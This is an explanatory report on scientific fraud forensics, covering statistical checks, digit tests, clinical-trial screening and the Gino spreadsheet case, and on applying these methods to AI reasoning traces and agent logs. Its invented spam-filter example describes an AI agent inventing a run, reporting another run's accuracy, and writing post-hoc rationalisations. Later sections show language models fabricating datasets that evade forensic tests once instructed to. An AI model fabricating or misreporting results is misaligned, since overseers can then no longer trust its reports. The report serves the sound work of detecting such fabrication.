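# What scientific fraud forensics teaches about detecting fabricated reasoning trails

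## What counts as a reasoning trail and what makes one fabricated

Scientific fraud forensics is the work of finding out whether a research record is genuine. Universities, journals and government offices do this when someone doubts a result, and some researchers check published papers on their own initiative. Investigators seldom saw the experiment, so they use surviving evidence, such as spreadsheets, images and notebook pages, to try to establish whether it took place and produced the reported results.

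AI systems now write documents of this kind too. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, can write out steps towards an answer before giving it. An AI agent, a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, can run an experiment and then write the paper about it. A reader of either is in roughly the same position as a fraud investigator, with a record of work that nobody watched. In this report, a reasoning trail is any record that someone offers as showing how a conclusion came about, whether it is a notebook, a derivation, a log or a model's written reasoning.

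### Notebooks and raw data

Hill (2024), in *Keeping an Electronic Lab Notebook*, a course for trainees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's biomedical research agency), defines a laboratory notebook as a complete record of the rationale for an experiment, the methods, and the results with their interpretation. Under NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2023), another researcher should be able to reconstruct the work from the records. The guidelines also include a lawyers' saying, "if it wasn't written down, it didn't happen". Fraud investigators have the opposite worry, that the records describe work that was never done.

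Many notebook practices make sense only because someone may later doubt the contents. Under NIH's *Guidelines for Scientific Record Keeping* (2008), a scientist strikes out an error with a single line, never erases it, and initials and dates the correction. For work that might lead to a patent, a witness who understands the research but is not a co-inventor periodically signs the entries. Hill tells trainees to record outliers and failed experiments as well, and one NIH-approved electronic notebook does not let users delete data. An honest notebook is therefore fairly untidy, with a visible history of changes. Good records can also help a scientist refute a false accusation.

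Raw data are the observations from which everything else in a paper derives. The US rule for nonclinical laboratory studies (tests of a drug in animals, for example), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), counts worksheets, records and notes as raw data if they result from original observations and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study. In NIH's example of a brain-imaging study, the scans are primary data, and the tables and figures that researchers make from them are secondary. Someone could change the data at any step between the two, so the Office of Research Integrity (2025), the federal office that oversees misconduct cases in health research, wants the original data files with their metadata (information about the file itself) rather than a screenshot. A mismatch between the source file and the published figure may be a sign that someone altered or invented the result.

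### Fabrication and falsification

The US regulation 42 CFR Part 93 defines fabrication and falsification for research supported by the Public Health Service, including NIH. The current text (Federal Register, 2024) applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating "research materials, equipment, or processes", or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. The regulation defines "research record" broadly, with examples ranging from raw data and notebooks to theses, lab meeting reports and online content.

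Both definitions describe acts by a person. Under Part 93, the accused is always an individual, honest error is exempt, and a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. So a language model cannot commit research misconduct in the legal sense, although someone using one can. NIH (2026) lists generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way as possible fabrication or falsification.

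Whether an invented reference counts as fabrication depends on how one reads the words "data or results". NIH also says that presenting AI-generated references as real could count as fabrication. The Office of Research Integrity seems to read the definition more narrowly in its own guidance on generative AI, released in August 2026. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a commentary by the consultancy Ankura, a made-up citation may fall outside the definition unless the references are themselves part of the data, as they can be in a literature review.

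The terms fabrication and falsification are still useful for classifying records without judging guilt, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Fabrication means reporting data, events or results that never existed. Falsification means altering or omitting real data or steps so that the record misstates the work. AI output needs a third term, misattribution, which means reporting a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that did not produce it.

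### Traces, logs and reports

A language model writes all its text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) studies Qwen 3-4B, a small model with a setting that determines whether it writes these steps first or answers straight away. In an example from Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the question is how many pamphlets there are in boxes of several sizes, and the model can write out the equation and then the total. The result sounds like a tutor helping a student,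 which is part of why people are inclined to believe it.

An agent log is a record made by the software around the model. When the agent writes a command, this software runs it on a real computer, captures the output and returns it to the model as text. The log records the commands, the files written and the outputs returned. Because the model writes the commands but not the outputs, the log is closer to a file saved by a laboratory instrument than to anything the scientist writes by hand. This holds only as far as the set-up enforces it, since an agent with permission to write to the log's folder could change the log.

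The last part is the final report, a summary the model writes in its own words for whoever set the task. Many readers see only this report, though nothing in the loop forces it to match the log or even the trace.

### One number, four histories

People who ask whether a trail is "real" may be asking about its event authenticity, its faithfulness, or its provenance. A trail has event authenticity if the events it reports took place. It is faithful if its written steps reflect what produced the conclusion. Its provenance is the documented history of who or what made it, when, and what anyone changed afterwards.

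An invented example shows how these differ. A company asks an agent to measure a spam filter's accuracy on 1,000 hand-labelled test messages. The agent reports 84.7%. Its trail consists of a trace, a log and a well-written final report. At least four different histories could have produced this trail.

In *the invented run*, the model never ran the filter. It wrote in its trace that the filter had classified 847 of the 1,000 messages correctly, divided, and reported the result. This is fabrication, although the trace may still be faithful in a narrow sense, because the model did derive its answer from the line about 847 messages. A reader can detect the fabrication from the log, which is genuine and contains no command that runs the filter.

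*The borrowed number.* The agent ran the filter twice, once on the messages its developers had used to build it and once on the test messages. The test run came out at 81.2%, but the report gives the other run's 84.7% as the test accuracy. This is misattribution, because 84.7% is a real result from a different run. A trace that mentions taking the number from the other file would be faithful and would contradict the report.

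*The fitted explanation.* The instructions included a note from a colleague who had got 84.7% with a cutoff of 0.6 (the score above which the filter marks a message as spam). The agent chose 0.6 to match that result, then ran the filter on the test messages and got 84.7%. The trace, however, contains a paragraph that presents 0.6 as the result of weighing the harm from false alarms. Every event in the trace happened, but the stated reason for the cutoff is a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen for another reason.

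*The edited log.* The agent ran the filter, got 84.7%, and described its steps accurately. A week later an engineer deleted a password from the log, saved the file over the original and left no note. Every remaining line is true, but an auditor can't tell from the file whether the engineer removed anything else. If the engineer had also deleted a failed first run, the edit would have been falsification, and the log would no longer have been an accurate record of what happened.

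| History | Did the reported events happen? | Do the written steps reflect what produced the answer? | Is the record the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented run | No | Yes, as far as the arithmetic goes | Yes |
| Borrowed number | In part: real runs, wrong pairing | Only if the trace mentions the other run | Yes |
| Fitted explanation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edited log | Yes | Yes | No |

A check aimed at one column can miss a failure in another. Running the filter again would expose the borrowed number but confirm the fitted explanation, because the filter does score 84.7% at that cutoff. It might even confirm the invented run, if the model guessed well.

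Three of these histories closely resemble clinical research cases that the Office of Research Integrity lists. Some staff created records of interviews that never took place and of follow-up calls to patients who had already died. Others presented data from earlier contacts with patients as current, which the office classes as falsification. Others altered the dates on patient screening logs. The list has nothing like the fitted explanation, probably because Part 93 is about data and results. A scientist who follows a hunch and later writes it up as a deduction has misdescribed how the idea arose, but if the data are sound, that hardly looks like fabrication or falsification. The gap matters more for AI systems, because people read traces to learn why a model gave its answer.

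### The argument for borrowing the methods

The case for turning fraud forensics on AI output comes down to four premises:

1. Inventing a record leaves marks that recording does not.
2. The auditor knows what honest records look like.
3. The auditor can reach evidence that the author did not write.
4. The author has not been shaped to pass the test.

If all four hold, an auditor has good reason to distrust a record that shows signs of fabrication, and to trust one if a careful search finds none.

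The premise that fabrication leaves marks assumes that a real measurement picks up details nobody chose, such as noise, rounding and the occasional failed attempt. Someone inventing data has to imagine these details, and people are bad at that. At this point in the argument, it is an open question whether language models are bad at it in the same way.

It is comparatively easy to know what honest records look like in a laboratory with rules like NIH's. If corrections must stay visible and failures must be recorded, a notebook with neither is a little suspicious. Agent logs and reasoning traces are much newer kinds of record, and their form depends on the model and the software around it.

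Access to outside evidence can be almost enough to decide a case. An auditor who has the instrument's own file can check whether the published number differs from it, even if that number looks plausible. Under the US rules in Part 93, as they stand in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), a researcher's refusal to hand over records they claim to have is evidence of misconduct. With AI, the evidence may no longer exist. Ankura points out that it can be scattered over personal devices, third-party platforms and transient chat histories, and that the August 2026 guidance does not specify which AI-generated materials researchers should keep.

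The premise about the author matters most when an auditor finds no anomalies in a record. A human forger may read up on a statistical test and work around it. Developers train a model over many rounds towards whatever scores well, and if passing the test is part of the score, training can remove the signs of fabrication without making the record any more accurate. An anomaly would still count against such an author, but the auditor could infer much less from finding none.

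### Where a notebook and a trace differ

All four premises assume that a record describes something separate from itself, which is nearly always true of a lab notebook. Whether a gel ran does not depend on what someone wrote about it, so the auditor's job is to compare the entry with the event.

A reasoning trace may be part of the computation it seems to report. A model computes each token from all the text so far, so it draws the answer $a$ from a probability distribution $p(a \mid q, r)$, conditioned on both the question $q$ and the trace $r$. Removing the trace may therefore change the answer. Li and colleagues distinguish traces that are functionally part of the computation from traces that serve mainly as post-hoc rationalisation, and growing evidence suggests that some traces are of the second kind. The warning sign is that replacing $r$ with a trace that contains a mistake barely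 changes the answer probabilities. Such a trace is called post-hoc because the model settled on the answer internally before writing the trace, even though the trace appears first on the page.

Human records can also be part of the work they record. NIH's 2008 guidelines describe a notebook as a record of "both physical and mental activity", and for a theorist, working on paper is much of the research. In an interview transcript published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the physicist Richard Feynman tells the historian interviewing him that he dated every page of a research notebook "as a result of you". He added the dates for the historian, but the calculations were part of his research. Still, nobody can return Feynman to the middle of a page, change a line and see whether he reaches the same result.

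As Amii explains, anyone who controls a language model's software can stop the model, edit its trace and restart it, and the model cannot distinguish the edited text from its own. Researchers can use such edits to test a trace's faithfulness, a test with no counterpart in a misconduct inquiry. The edits also make it harder to establish a trace's provenance, because the model continues as smoothly after someone else's sentence as after its own.

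Real traces mix reports of outside events with steps in the work. An auditor can check a report such as "The filter got 847 of 1,000 right" against the log, as one would check a notebook entry against an instrument file. "So the accuracy is 84.7%" is a step in the work, and there is no outside record to check it against. An auditor can find out whether that step mattered only by looking at what the model does without it.

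## Numbers that are impossible or too unlikely

An auditor who has only the published paper can still check its numbers. Some checks look for impossible values, such as an average that whole-number data could not produce at the reported sample size. An impossible value means that something in the record is wrong, though it may only be a typing error. Other checks look for values that are possible but would seldom appear in honest data. These values are weaker evidence, and an auditor can identify them only after working out how honest data vary. Both kinds of check bear on event authenticity, not on why a scientist or a model reached a conclusion.

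### Means that no data could produce

Suppose 28 people each rate their mood from 1 to 7, and a paper gives the average as 5.19. Every rating is a whole number, so their total $S$ is a whole number too, and the mean has to be

$$M = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad N = 28.$$

No set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean of 5.19. The ratings would have to add up to about 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, and the nearest whole-number totals, 145 and 146, give means that round to 5.18 and 5.21. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) named this check after the "granularity-related inconsistency of means" that it finds.

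The possible means for 28 people are 1/28, or about 0.036, apart, while a paper that reports two decimals can print values 0.01 apart. Only about 28 in every 100 two-decimal values are therefore possible, so the test catches about 72% of means that someone made up without thinking about the total. For any $N$ below 100, it catches a proportion of about $1 - N/100$. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test has no power. Averaging four questions per person has the same effect as having four times as many people, so the test can't detect a made-up four-question average even for 28 people, because 28 × 4 is 112. The test also doesn't apply to quantities such as weight or reaction time, which don't come in whole units.

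Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. Of these, 36 seemed to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. These counts are not a reliable measure of fraud, because an apparently impossible mean can have an innocent cause. If one of the 28 people had skipped the mood question, the real $N$ would be 27, and 140/27 does round to 5.19. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 of the articles. In a master's thesis at York University in Canada, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) counts nine cases in which the test had pointed to a genuine error. A later extension, GRIMMER, applies the same reasoning to standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread), since the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number.

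### Half the articles contain an error

Significance tests allow a similar check. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. Papers usually print the p-value alongside a test statistic, such as t, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Those two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it and compare the result with the printed one.

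*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) checked p-values in bulk with a program called statcheck. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. For example, statcheck accepts t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055. The reported 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613.

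They ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. About 9.7% of the p-values did not match their test statistics, and 1.4% had a gross mismatch, meaning it moved the result across the .05 line. Because an article contains many p-values, 49.6% of the articles had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Some authors may round in their own favour or check welcome results less carefully.

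Because half the articles in well-known journals contain an inconsistency, finding one is very weak evidence that the authors invented anything. A misplaced decimal point, such as 1.203 instead of 12.03, is enough to cause one. The program also makes mistakes. It missed about a third of the results in a sample that other researchers had checked by hand, mostly because the authors had put an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value or had reported the result in a table. It can also wrongly flag p-values that authors have corrected for multiple tests. And a forger who invents raw data and analyzes them with ordinary statistics software will report p-values that match the test statistics.

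### The digits nobody thinks about

The other family of tests examines details that chance determines in a genuine measurement. *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5179. A technician who repeats the count might get 5118 or 5134. The digits on the left reflect the biology, but those on the right are mostly noise. If such counts spread over a range much wider than ten units, each final digit should appear about a tenth of the time.

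To test this, an auditor counts how often each last digit $d$ occurs, calls that count $O_d$, and compares it with the expected count $E$, which is a tenth of the total:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E)^2}{E}$$

Here is an invented count for 100 numbers, so that $E$ is 10.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 8 |

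The surplus of sevens adds (19 − 10)²/10 = 8.1 to the sum, and the shortage of zeros adds 4.9. The total for all ten digits is 19.0. With ten possible digits, and so nine degrees of freedom, uniform digits give a value at least that high about one time in 40, so an auditor who checks 40 honest columns should expect to find one like it.

ORI describes two cases in which investigators could compare suspect numbers with supported ones from the same notebook or table, a better baseline than a textbook expectation. In the first, tapes from the counting machine supported some of the radioactivity counts in a researcher's notebook. Other counts could not be real, because nobody had cut the radioactive spots out of the experimental sheets to put them in the machine. The last digits of the impossible counts differed significantly from uniform, while those of the supported counts did not. The researcher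 accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funding. In the second case, the notebooks supported every column of a published table except one, and only that column failed the digit test. The paper was retracted, and in a related settlement the government recovered more than $1 million from two universities.

Comparing numbers within one source is important because honest people have digit habits too. Someone reading a dial may round to the nearest 5, for instance, but that habit should also show up in the supported numbers. In both cases, physical or documentary evidence had already separated the suspect numbers from the rest, so the accusation did not have to rest on the digits alone. An appeals panel was unpersuaded by such statistics in the case of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari.

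According to ORI, forgers fail because they have to get the left-hand digits right for the result to look plausible, but give little thought to the others. Trying harder may not help much, since many people in a 1995 experiment that ORI cites could not produce uniform digits even when instructed to.

First digits follow a different rule, known as Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with digit $d$ is $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. Auditors use the law to pick out suspicious figures in company accounts, but it suits few psychology datasets. Its requirements, according to Crone, include a wide range, little rounding and at least 250 observations.

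### Groups that are too alike

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides which patients get which treatment. Any difference between the groups before treatment starts is therefore luck, and an auditor can work out how much luck to expect. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the two average ages then has a standard error of

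$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 2 \text{ years.}$$

A gap of two or three years is not unusual, but a gap of less than a tenth of a year should occur in only about 4% of trials. The probability of five unrelated measurements all matching that closely is about one in ten million. A forger who thinks random groups should look the same can easily produce such a table.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, turned this into a method. For each baseline variable, he calculates several p-values, using standard tests and simulations that allow for rounding, and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. He then combines the variables into a single p-value for the trial. Across genuine trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster near either end is suspicious because it means the groups are too similar or too different.

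*Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024) traces this work back to a review of 737 trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a prolific Japanese anaesthesiologist in that field, and found that the baseline measurements varied far too little between groups. By 2015, 183 of Fujii's papers had been retracted. The case was so strong largely because it covered so many trials, since a degree of similarity that might be luck in one trial is very hard to put down to luck in 168.

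Carlisle later screened more than 5,000 trials by many different authors and found extreme p-values in more than 80, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’*. An extreme value need not mean deceit. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated and retracted PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with a baseline p-value below 10⁻²¹, but Carlisle attributes every case he had detected except this one to deceit. Measurements such as height and weight are also correlated, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent exaggerates how unlikely the data are.

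Probably the most useful finding for anyone thinking about AI is that Carlisle found false data far more often in trials where he could see the raw data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for every patient, and in 6 of the 373 trials (2%) without one. He judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets and 3 of those without to be "zombies", his word for trials so badly affected that they could not be saved.

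The two sets of trials were not equivalent. At first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets mainly when something already looked wrong. From early 2019 the journal routinely asked for them, though mostly from the countries that submitted the most trials, and the share with false data stayed above 40%. More seriously, Carlisle decided which trials were false himself, without an independent authority to confirm it. He knew who the authors were, and he counted incorrect calculations as false data along with copied rows. The 44% is therefore not a fraud rate, but it does show how much more there is to find in a spreadsheet than in a summary table, which typically reports about five baseline variables.

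Most of what he found was repetition. He coloured the cells by value, sorted the columns, and looked for sequences that occurred twice. One spreadsheet of 536 rows looked normal until he sorted it by age, height and weight, which revealed copied blocks. In another trial, he missed the repeated sequences until the fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. His own baseline test would have missed most of the trials with false data, because 84% of them had an unremarkable p-value above 0.01. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how the journal's editors later requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial they sent to peer review in the nine months from June 2023.

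### Trying the tests on known fakes

Famous cases are poor evidence of how well a test works, because they are the ones in which it worked. To measure that, researchers need records they already know to be genuine or fabricated. Hartgerink and colleagues created such a set by asking psychologists to invent summary results for four well-known experiments. They offered a $30 gift card for taking part and another $50 for the three participants whose fakes were hardest to detect. They then mixed the 39 invented sets of results with 36 genuine ones from a large replication project.

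They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random invented set as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Looking for odd patterns in the nonsignificant p-values scored 0.52 to 0.54, and checking whether the effect was implausibly large scored 0.74. Variance analysis, which checks whether the reported standard deviations are too similar, scored 0.77. The same idea had exposed two psychologists, Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna, a few years earlier. But it scored this well only when the team analysed the different experimental conditions separately. When they wrongly assumed that all conditions in genuine data had the same underlying spread, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, even though the calculation was otherwise the same.

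A second study used invented data for individual participants. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) describes the plan, which was to give researchers who had published on a standard reaction-time task 45 minutes to invent results for 25 imaginary people. By Crone's account, the most reliable methods across the two studies were variance analysis, checks for extreme effect sizes, and checks on whether the variables correlated as they do in real data. Benford's law did about as well as guessing.

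People who invent data for a gift card may behave differently from people who do it to advance their careers, so Crone studied real cases. The thesis compares 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar articles from the same journals and years.

| Measure | Retracted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Means that pass GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| p-values with a minor error | 5.87% | 9.27% |
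| p-values with a major error | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Articles with an odd distribution of p-values | 0% | 3.09% |
| Median effect size (difference in standard deviations) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The retracted articles were, if anything, tidier than the honest ones. Only the size of the effects distinguished them, and when Crone tested articles one at a time, that method flagged 19 of the 36 it could be used on. The result should be discounted somewhat because Crone often had to estimate group sizes, which weakens GRIM, and because many of the retracted papers came from one man, Diederik Stapel, so the sample partly reflects his habits. Still, it seems unlikely from these numbers that any of the tests could identify a fraudulent paper on its own. The successes with Fujii and in ORI's notebooks depended on additional data, either a great many trials by one author or genuine numbers from the same person.

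### Data invented by language models

Whether these checks work on AI depends on how well models invent numbers. In 2023, a group including the eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4, then the main model behind ChatGPT, invent data for a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. The invented data favoured one kind, whereas a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both, the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

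At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the dataset. Many patients' first names did not match their recorded sex. Vision before and after surgery showed no correlation with the eye-imaging test, according to *Nature*'s report as reposted by AI Scholar. The imaging values passed a check for non-random patterns, but too many ages ended in 7 or 8. A separate analysis on a researcher's blog, Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, found that one measure of eyesight took only five values and that second and third digits failed a chi-square test.

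These are recognisably human mistakes, and two years later the same group showed how easily instructions could remove them. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies, then ran 304 forensic tests on them. The tests found 103 signs of fabrication. Mismatched names, weekend baseline visits and very weak correlations appeared 12 times each, while repetitive last digits appeared only 7 times. The team then gave a custom version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws and had it make 12 more datasets. This time, 14 of the 304 tests found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

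Language models favour some numbers over others when asked to pick one at random. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computed the exact probability that a range of downloadable models give to each integer when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs that allowed a comparison, the version trained to follow instructions was further from uniform than the raw model it came from. The trained versions gave multiples of 10 between 0% and 12% of the probability that a uniform choice would, and almost never chose the ends of the range. One small model, asked for a number from 1 to 30 with the start of its answer already supplied, put practically all its probability on 17. If this bias carries over to invented measurements, few of them should end in zero. But the models had no common favourite for ranges larger than 1 to 10, so an auditor looking for a favourite number would need to know which model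 wrote the data.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models could sample from 15 statistical distributions. When a model wrote many values in one response, which is the closer match to inventing a dataset, the median pass rate was 7%. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. These failures can help an auditor spot invented data, but only if the model wrote the digits itself. A model that can run code can use an ordinary random number generator to produce ten thousand values with the right mean and spread, and their last digits will be uniform.

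*Benford's Curse* (2025) found that a large collection of training text follows Benford's law and that models pick up the same preference for small digits, most strongly at the first wrong digit of a wrong answer. A test that accepts numbers because their first digits follow Benford's law would therefore tend to accept numbers a model made up.

In 2023, missing correlations were the most telling flaw in fabricated data, but checkers can no longer count on finding them, at least where the relationship is familiar. In one experiment in *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a model invented voltage and current readings without special guidance. The noise looked close to normal and the two quantities rose together, much as in the real data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* argues more generally that a huge number of datasets share any given set of statistics, but only a tiny fraction of them could have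 come from the physical process. Matching the statistics is therefore not evidence that the data were measured.

The largest attempt to detect invented results, *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), examined tables in AI research papers. It compared 1,012 recent papers by people with 976 fake ones that GPT-4o wrote, complete with results tables. A separate language model then scored how predictable each table was, once for its headings and labels and once for its digits. In the fakes, the headings were conventional, but the digits were unusually unpredictable by comparison. The invented numbers were also too neat, with more repeated values, more columns in sorted order and fewer decimal places. Three doctoral students who tried to tell the tables apart by eye did only moderately better than chance.

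With all these features together, the detector caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers while wrongly flagging about 5% of the human ones. On papers by GPT-5.2, a later model, it caught 22% at the same false positive rate. The gap between headings and digits scored only 0.64 to 0.79 by itself, on the scale where 0.5 is chance, whereas the shape of the table (such as how many rows and columns it had) scored 0.96. All the fakes came from the same writing template, so the detector may have reached 93% partly by recognising the template. The collection also included no AI-written papers with real results, so the detector was not trained to distinguish an invented table from a genuine one that an AI typed up. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers a person should look at.

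### Too few numbers in a trace

These tests were made for material like datasets and results tables, which reasoning traces usually don't resemble. If a trace contains 20 numbers whose last digits are as lopsided as those in the invented count above, the chi-square value shrinks in proportion to the number of digits, from 19.0 to 3.8, which is unremarkable. Carlisle's method needs randomised groups and variance analysis needs a set of standard deviations, but a trace that works through an algebra problem or plans a piece of software has neither.

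Most of the numbers in a trace aren't measurements. Some come from the question, some are the results of arithmetic, and many repeat earlier numbers, so their last digits needn't be uniform. If a trace works out prices that all end in 99 cents, a digit test will find an enormous anomaly in a correct calculation. Pooling thousands of traces from one model would supply enough numbers, but it would mix problems whose honest traces have quite different patterns. The same mistake pushed variance analysis below chance in Hartgerink's first study.

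Checks for impossible values do better because they can work on a single number. If the company with the spam filter had used 60 test messages instead of 1,000, the agent's reported accuracy of 84.7% would be impossible, since 50 out of 60 is 83.3% and 51 out of 60 is 85.0%. But with 1,000 messages, every percentage with one decimal is possible. And a model that makes up a whole number of correct answers and then divides, as in the invented run, will pass the check at any sample size. Impossible values make up only a small share of the fabrications that auditors have found in AI agents' papers.

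When an agent has really run an experiment, its log and output files contain long columns of measurements, with a value for every test message or training step. An auditor could run digit tests on these columns, but can also check whether the files contain the number given in the report.

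## Tracing a record to where it came from

An output file can confirm a number in an agent's report only if the agent didn't write that number into the file itself. More generally, a record supports a claim to the extent that whoever made the claim could not have written the record. Provenance evidence is evidence about a record's origin or history that meets this condition at least in part. The counting-machine tapes in the ORI case met it well because the machine printed them, whereas a summary table typed by the researcher would not have met it at all. Most digital records fall in between, as a long dispute over a psychology spreadsheet shows.

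### Six rows out of sequence

Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor until 2025, co-wrote a 2012 paper on dishonesty. In one of its experiments, 101 people solved maths puzzles for money, then filled in a mock tax form with their earnings and travel costs. Those who signed an honesty pledge at the top of the form claimed $5.27 in travel costs on average, and those who signed at the bottom claimed $9.62. A third group signed nothing.

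In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson examined the spreadsheet behind this result, which had been online since 2020. The three are business school professors who run Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research. The rows were sorted by group and then by participant number, with a few exceptions. Six neighbouring rows were out of sequence, and two rows listed participant 49 with the same age, sex and degree subject. Data Colada knew of no way to sort the data into this order. These eight rows also showed a huge effect in the direction the original paper predicted.

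The next clue came from inside the file. An Excel file is really a zip archive of smaller files, and one of them, calcChain.xml, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. Data Colada explains its use with a multiplication table:

1. Someone types in the seven times table from top to bottom, and Excel lists the formulas in that order.
2. They move the row for 6 × 7 to the bottom of the table.
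3. Excel still calculates that row between 5 × 7 and 7 × 7, so its place in the list gives away where it used to be.

Data Colada then looked up the six rows.

| Row | Participant | Group in the posted file | Place in the calculation order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 and 72 | 51 and 52 | Signed at top; signed at bottom | Between participants 50 and 53, who signed nothing |
| 68 | 12 | Signed at top | Between participants 8 and 13, who signed at the bottom |
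| 69 | 101 | Signed at top | Unclear, probably among those who signed nothing |
| 70 | 7 | Signed at bottom | Between participants 3 and 10, who signed nothing |
| 71 | 91 | Signed at bottom | Between participants 90 and 92, who also signed at the bottom |

They concluded that someone had moved rows from one group to another by hand. Row 71 doesn't fit that explanation well, since a move within the same group changes nothing. They acknowledged that they might be misreading it.

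### Gino's reply

Gino denies altering any data. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, she argues that ordinary actions, such as sorting or dragging a formula down a column, can reorder the list, and that Excel sometimes rearranges it to calculate faster. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows have at least one formula out of order. Her best guess is that assistants stacked the paper forms by group and typed them in, with a few forms out of place. She also accuses Data Colada of choosing its rows selectively, saying that it ignored a second duplicate participant number, 13, and left the no-signature group out of its test. The ten rows she thinks it should have flagged show no significant effect (p = .099).

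She is right about the software. According to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*, Excel may reorder the list whenever someone edits or recalculates the workbook, and different series of edits can produce the same list. So the list alone can't prove that anyone moved a row. But her explanation doesn't fit the participant numbers as well. Five of the six rows are in the list exactly where their numbers belong, four of them in a different group, and neither Excel's reordering nor a misplaced form seems likely to produce that pattern.

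The two sides also disagree about whether the suspicious rows mattered. Gino reports that the paper's findings hold without her ten rows. But in her own analysis, the result for travel costs is no longer significant without Data Colada's eight. *The Gino-Colada Affair*, a separate re-analysis, found the same after dropping only the six.

calcChain is useful mainly because hardly anyone knows it exists. Someone who knew about it could have edited it, so it only partly meets the condition about who could have written a record.

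### The research assistant's copy

Harvard's investigators had stronger evidence because they had an earlier version of the data from the research assistant who had helped with the study. A forensic firm compared the two files and matched 90 of the 101 published rows by participant number and group. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), a later Data Colada post based on court documents, checked the 11 unmatched rows. These included all eight participant numbers the blog had flagged (the six in the table, participant 49 and one from the no-signature group). The odds of that happening by chance are about one in a billion.

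The assistant's file had two participants numbered 13 but only one numbered 49. This suggests that the duplicate 13, which Data Colada had ignored, was an honest mistake and that the duplicate 49, which it had flagged, was not. The firm also found unexplained changes in 52% of the responses, much more than Data Colada had found.

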